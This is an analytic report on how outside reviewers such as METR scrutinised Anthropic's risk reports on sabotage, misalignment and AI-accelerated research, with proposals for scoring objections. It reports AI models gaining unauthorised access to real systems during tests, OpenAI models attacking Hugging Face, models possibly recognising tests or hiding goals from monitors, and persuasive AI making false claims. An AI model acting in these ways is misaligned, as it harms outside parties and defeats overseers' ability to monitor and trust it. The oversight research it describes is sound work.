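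AI systems can argue persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared their ability to change opinions with that of humans in written conversations about British political issues. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems changed participants' opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

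The AI systems' advantage came largely from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to messages of human length at human speed, the systems made about 12 and no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Those who heard a higher proportion of inaccurate claims were about as likely as others to think their partner had made things up.

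In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked more than 466,000 of their claims. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A patients' association that asked a model for the most convincing case against a release might get one with several false claims, which would discredit the sound objections.

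The listeners in these studies were members of the public in short conversations, and most of the effect faded within months. A panel of experts with documents to consult should be harder to mislead. However, if the panel decides within days and the model goes on sale the following week, any effect would have little time to fade first.

#### Whose model argues the case

According to the 2026 study, cheap advocacy could narrow the gap between rich and poor parties by helping small charities compete with better-funded rivals, or widen it by shifting influence to whoever has the most capable systems. In a dispute about a release, the developer has an advantage because it can use the unreleased model to write the argument for releasing it, while the association has to use an older one.

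The association would also have to trust the model acting as its advocate. Developers can decide which positions their models will argue for, so a model made by the company under challenge is a poor choice, and one made by a rival may exaggerate the danger. Using two or three models from different companies, or an open model that the association runs on its own computers, would reduce the risk. A developer that wanted to treat its critics fairly could give them the model it uses itself, under the same security rules as an embedded evaluator, but the critics would still need another model to check that model's work.

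Claims are easier to check when they come with their evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a tool marked debaters' quotations as verified only if they matched the story word for word, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. A panel could similarly require both sides to link each factual claim to a passage in a test report, and disregard any claim without a link. It could then check a random sample of the links and hold a named person on each side responsible for errors.

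This would catch invented evidence but not missing evidence. A model that has read only the published safety case can question the case's assumptions about hospitals, but someone still has to ask the technicians whether those assumptions are true.

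## What outside challenges have changed at AI companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give more direct evidence than laboratory experiments of what an outside critic can achieve at an AI company. METR published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, and for several of them it listed what Anthropic had changed in response. Nobody assigned METR to oppose a release, so these were not full adversarial reviews, but METR made specific objections and Anthropic answered many of them.

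### The pilot report, October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. It based its very low estimate of this risk on the claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

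In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion and its claim about reliability, and mostly agreed with its other two claims. METR's main concern was that the model might have bad tendencies that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, though it thought this unlikely. METR had read the unredacted report, a draft by Anthropic's internal reviewers and samples of data from Anthropic's tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed to interview only one, whose account was consistent with those answers.

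METR's most productive question was whether training had pushed the model to make its chain of thought look good. This matters because monitors rely on the chain of thought. Anthropic first told METR that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also advised Anthropic to avoid this pressure, and Anthropic proposed steps toward doing so in future models.

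An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published review listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion. METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October, after Anthropic had released both of the models it covered.

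### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's next report, one of the version it received on 11 February 2026 and one of the version Anthropic had revised by 3 March. Anthropic again judged the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

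METR made two main objections in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. First, Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without examining in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. If it did, its good behaviour would be much weaker evidence. Second, Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own staff. METR was also uncertain about one of Anthropic's four supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from these tests.

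After Anthropic's revisions, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had considered mainly one stage of training as a source of dangerous goals, which could also arise at other stages. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Both issues concern the argument itself, so Anthropic seems to have changed more than its wording. METR's two main objections remained.

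Anthropic's private answers did not always reassure METR. Anthropic said one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

METR also said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence, but it was not available on the day of the release, and it depended on someone noticing any incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real system during a cybersecurity test in January. This happened in testing, so METR's statement about public use was accurate, but Anthropic did not discover the incident until August,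 five months after METR's review.

### The survey of 16 employees, May 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the danger that a model could automate research and development, including AI research. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Its older tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on the staff survey. METR received the survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress.

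The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40 per cent or zero. METR points out in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the survey's title and wording may also have encouraged people to rule the ability out.

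Anthropic contacted the five employees who had initially given more worrying answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was 15 answers below 50 per cent and one unknown. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

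METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning, arguing that ruling out full automation isn't enough because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still accepted the company's conclusion, because METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research and nobody had credibly reported otherwise in months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. The same review before the release, without that public record, could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion.

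METR began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. It then updated the review, removing one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to mention the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. These corrections would make the report more accurate but would not make the survey better evidence.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

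Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report was 186 pages long, and Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

METR in October reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low. METR made minor changes to its review after Anthropic commented on it, but none altered a conclusion.

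METR followed with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It had much more information for this review, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

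In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out most of the doubt, and a critic who had read only the public version could not have discovered this.

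Anthropic's August report came closer to the question METR had raised in May, because it covered how much AI was speeding up research as well as whether AI could take over that research. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes an updated threshold for automated research. METR's objection may have contributed to these changes, but Anthropic's models were also changing quickly, and the company could easily have seen the need itself.

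### Did any review stop a release?

The table separates changes to Anthropic's wording from changes to its analysis and its decisions.

| METR's review | Wording | Analysis | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More detail on how the models compared with earlier ones | New investigation of training pressure; revised sections | Steps proposed for training future models |
| March 2026 | Clearer reasoning on several minor points | Revisions that met two significant objections | None reported |
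| May 2026 | Two corrections expected | None reported | None reported |
| October 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| November 2026 | None reported | Anthropic promised its own analysis of its pace | None reported |

None of the reviews is known to have stopped or delayed a release. The first three covered models the public was already using. The August report also covered an unreleased model, but METR's reviews of it came more than two months after Anthropic published its conclusions.

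Anthropic has held models back for other reasons. In a reply quoted by thezvi, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. He presents this as a costly decision by Anthropic and does not credit an outside review.

Outsiders can evaluate a model before its release. METR published results of pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to its list of *Updates*. In those evaluations, however, METR tested the models, and it reviewed Anthropic's arguments later.

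### The report on Anthropic's pace

Alongside its November review, METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Over about 11 weeks, the investigators analysed internal data that Anthropic gave them, met regularly with two of its specialists, and did around 15 staff interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

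METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR still said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

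The redactions were far heavier than in earlier reviews. METR thought Anthropic's redactions in the pilot struck a reasonable balance, and in May 2026 Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

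His argument is plausible, since a rival that learned how Anthropic had sped up could do the same. But the more a technique accelerates AI research, the more useful the evidence is to rivals, so his argument will be strongest, and the public will see the least evidence, when the findings are most alarming. A second evaluator or a government body could reduce this problem by reading the full report in confidence and saying whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. thezvi goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supporting the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

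A second reader would be valuable because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR revised its view of what might slow Anthropic down several times as it received more detailed information, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine the evidence. Someone with only the public version can't repeat METR's analysis or find any mistakes in it.

The clearest result so far is McCandlish's promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, and announce further safety measures. The investigation probably does not explain Amodei's call for a slower industry, which he published on 12 September, while METR was still investigating. He could also see Anthropic's internal data without METR's help.

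### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR published proposals on 28 July for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. The proposals covered which questions to answer, what access investigators might need, and how to share the results. METR published its own brief investigation on 26 August. On 30 September its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the attack to the US Senate, which gave legislators an account from outside OpenAI.

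It is hard to say how much the inquiry changed at OpenAI. The company made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, but the attack had already given it reason to. Two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported several new weaknesses in October. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March, also with new findings. A company can fix specific weaknesses like these, and a later test can show whether the fix worked.

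The effect of METR's separate inquiry into incidents at Anthropic is easier to trace, because it led Anthropic to find another incident. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, the January one with the early version of Opus 4.6. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

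### What these cases can show

These cases are good evidence that outside scrutiny can expose errors a company has missed. Anthropic corrected its account of the training pressure after METR asked about it. An internal reviewer had examined the February report on automated research, but the report still listed the missing survey answer as a negative. Anthropic confirmed the facts behind these examples, so readers can accept them without trusting METR's general judgement.

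These cases are poor evidence about how often outside scrutiny works, because companies choose whether to take part. A company with a weak safety case has good reason not to invite METR. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's reviews in March, May and October 2026, so the most damaging review could have stayed private. But in March and May METR was free to say that it was reviewing the reports, and if no review had followed, attentive readers would have suspected a bad result. The sophisticated decision-maker in Milgrom and Roberts' model reasons the same way.

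There is also no comparison group. METR did not examine the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February 2026 report. Anthropic later disclosed that a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for 11 months, and it raised its earlier rating of the risk. This does not prove that the sections without an outside reviewer were less reliable, because METR says it lacks expertise in those fields and might well have missed the gap too.

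Even the falling number of issues in the pilot doesn't clearly show how much METR contributed. Anthropic's internal team reviewed the same drafts and might have raised some of the same points. METR's contribution was small if the internal team would have found most of them alone, but the count understates METR's effect if its questions also made that team more careful.

The most valuable effects of outside objections may leave no evidence. Suppose an objection leads a developer to fix a safeguard, and nobody then uses the model to attack a hospital. The attack might never have happened anyway. If the objection was mistaken and the developer wasted a month on a sound safeguard, the record would look the same. So neither a list of objections that led to changes nor a year without incidents after a release can settle whether the objections were worthwhile.

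### Records that would permit a test

METR already does part of what a proper test would need. It publishes its original reviews beside the updated ones, lists the issues it removed, and advises readers to rely on the originals. The test would also need objections made before the decision and someone to check later who was right.

Before a release, the developer would record its provisional decision. The opponent would then file dated objections, each listing the disputed claim, the requested change, and the evidence that would settle the dispute. The developer would answer in writing before making its final decision. Comparing the two decisions would show what changed after the objections, though a developer expecting criticism might already have improved its first version.

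Both sides would also state how likely each disputed claim is to be wrong. After six months or a year, a person with no stake in the result would decide whether it was. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, could then compare the two sides:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability that the claim is wrong, and o is 1 if it turns out to be wrong and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the developer says 5 per cent and the opponent says 60 per cent, the developer scores 0.90 and the opponent 0.16 if the claim proves wrong, and 0.0025 and 0.36 if it holds. One score is little evidence about either side, but an average over many claims would show whose warnings or reassurances deserve more weight. Developers would have to make claims that can be proved wrong, and METR complained in March that Anthropic's report contained too few of them.

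When a developer fixes an error in time, it could keep a secure copy of the earlier model and safeguards so that the scorer can test whether the objection was correct about that version. The log should include models the developer held back and objections it rejected, because a record of published releases alone would miss many of the most informative cases.

A company could also create a comparison group by giving every claim an ordinary review and choosing half at random for deeper outside scrutiny. This would avoid withholding review from a whole release that might be dangerous, which would be hard to defend. If deeper scrutiny reduced the share of claims that later proved wrong from 20 to 10 per cent, a study would need about 200 claims in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

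The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report had eight main claims. If each of the report's four risk areas had eight, and Anthropic published two reports a year, it would make 64 claims a year and take more than six years to reach 400. Four companies pooling their records at that rate could reach 400 in about a year and a half. Related claims tend to fail together, so the real study would take longer. Some claims would involve secrets, but the companies could give the full log to an outside body and publish only the scores.
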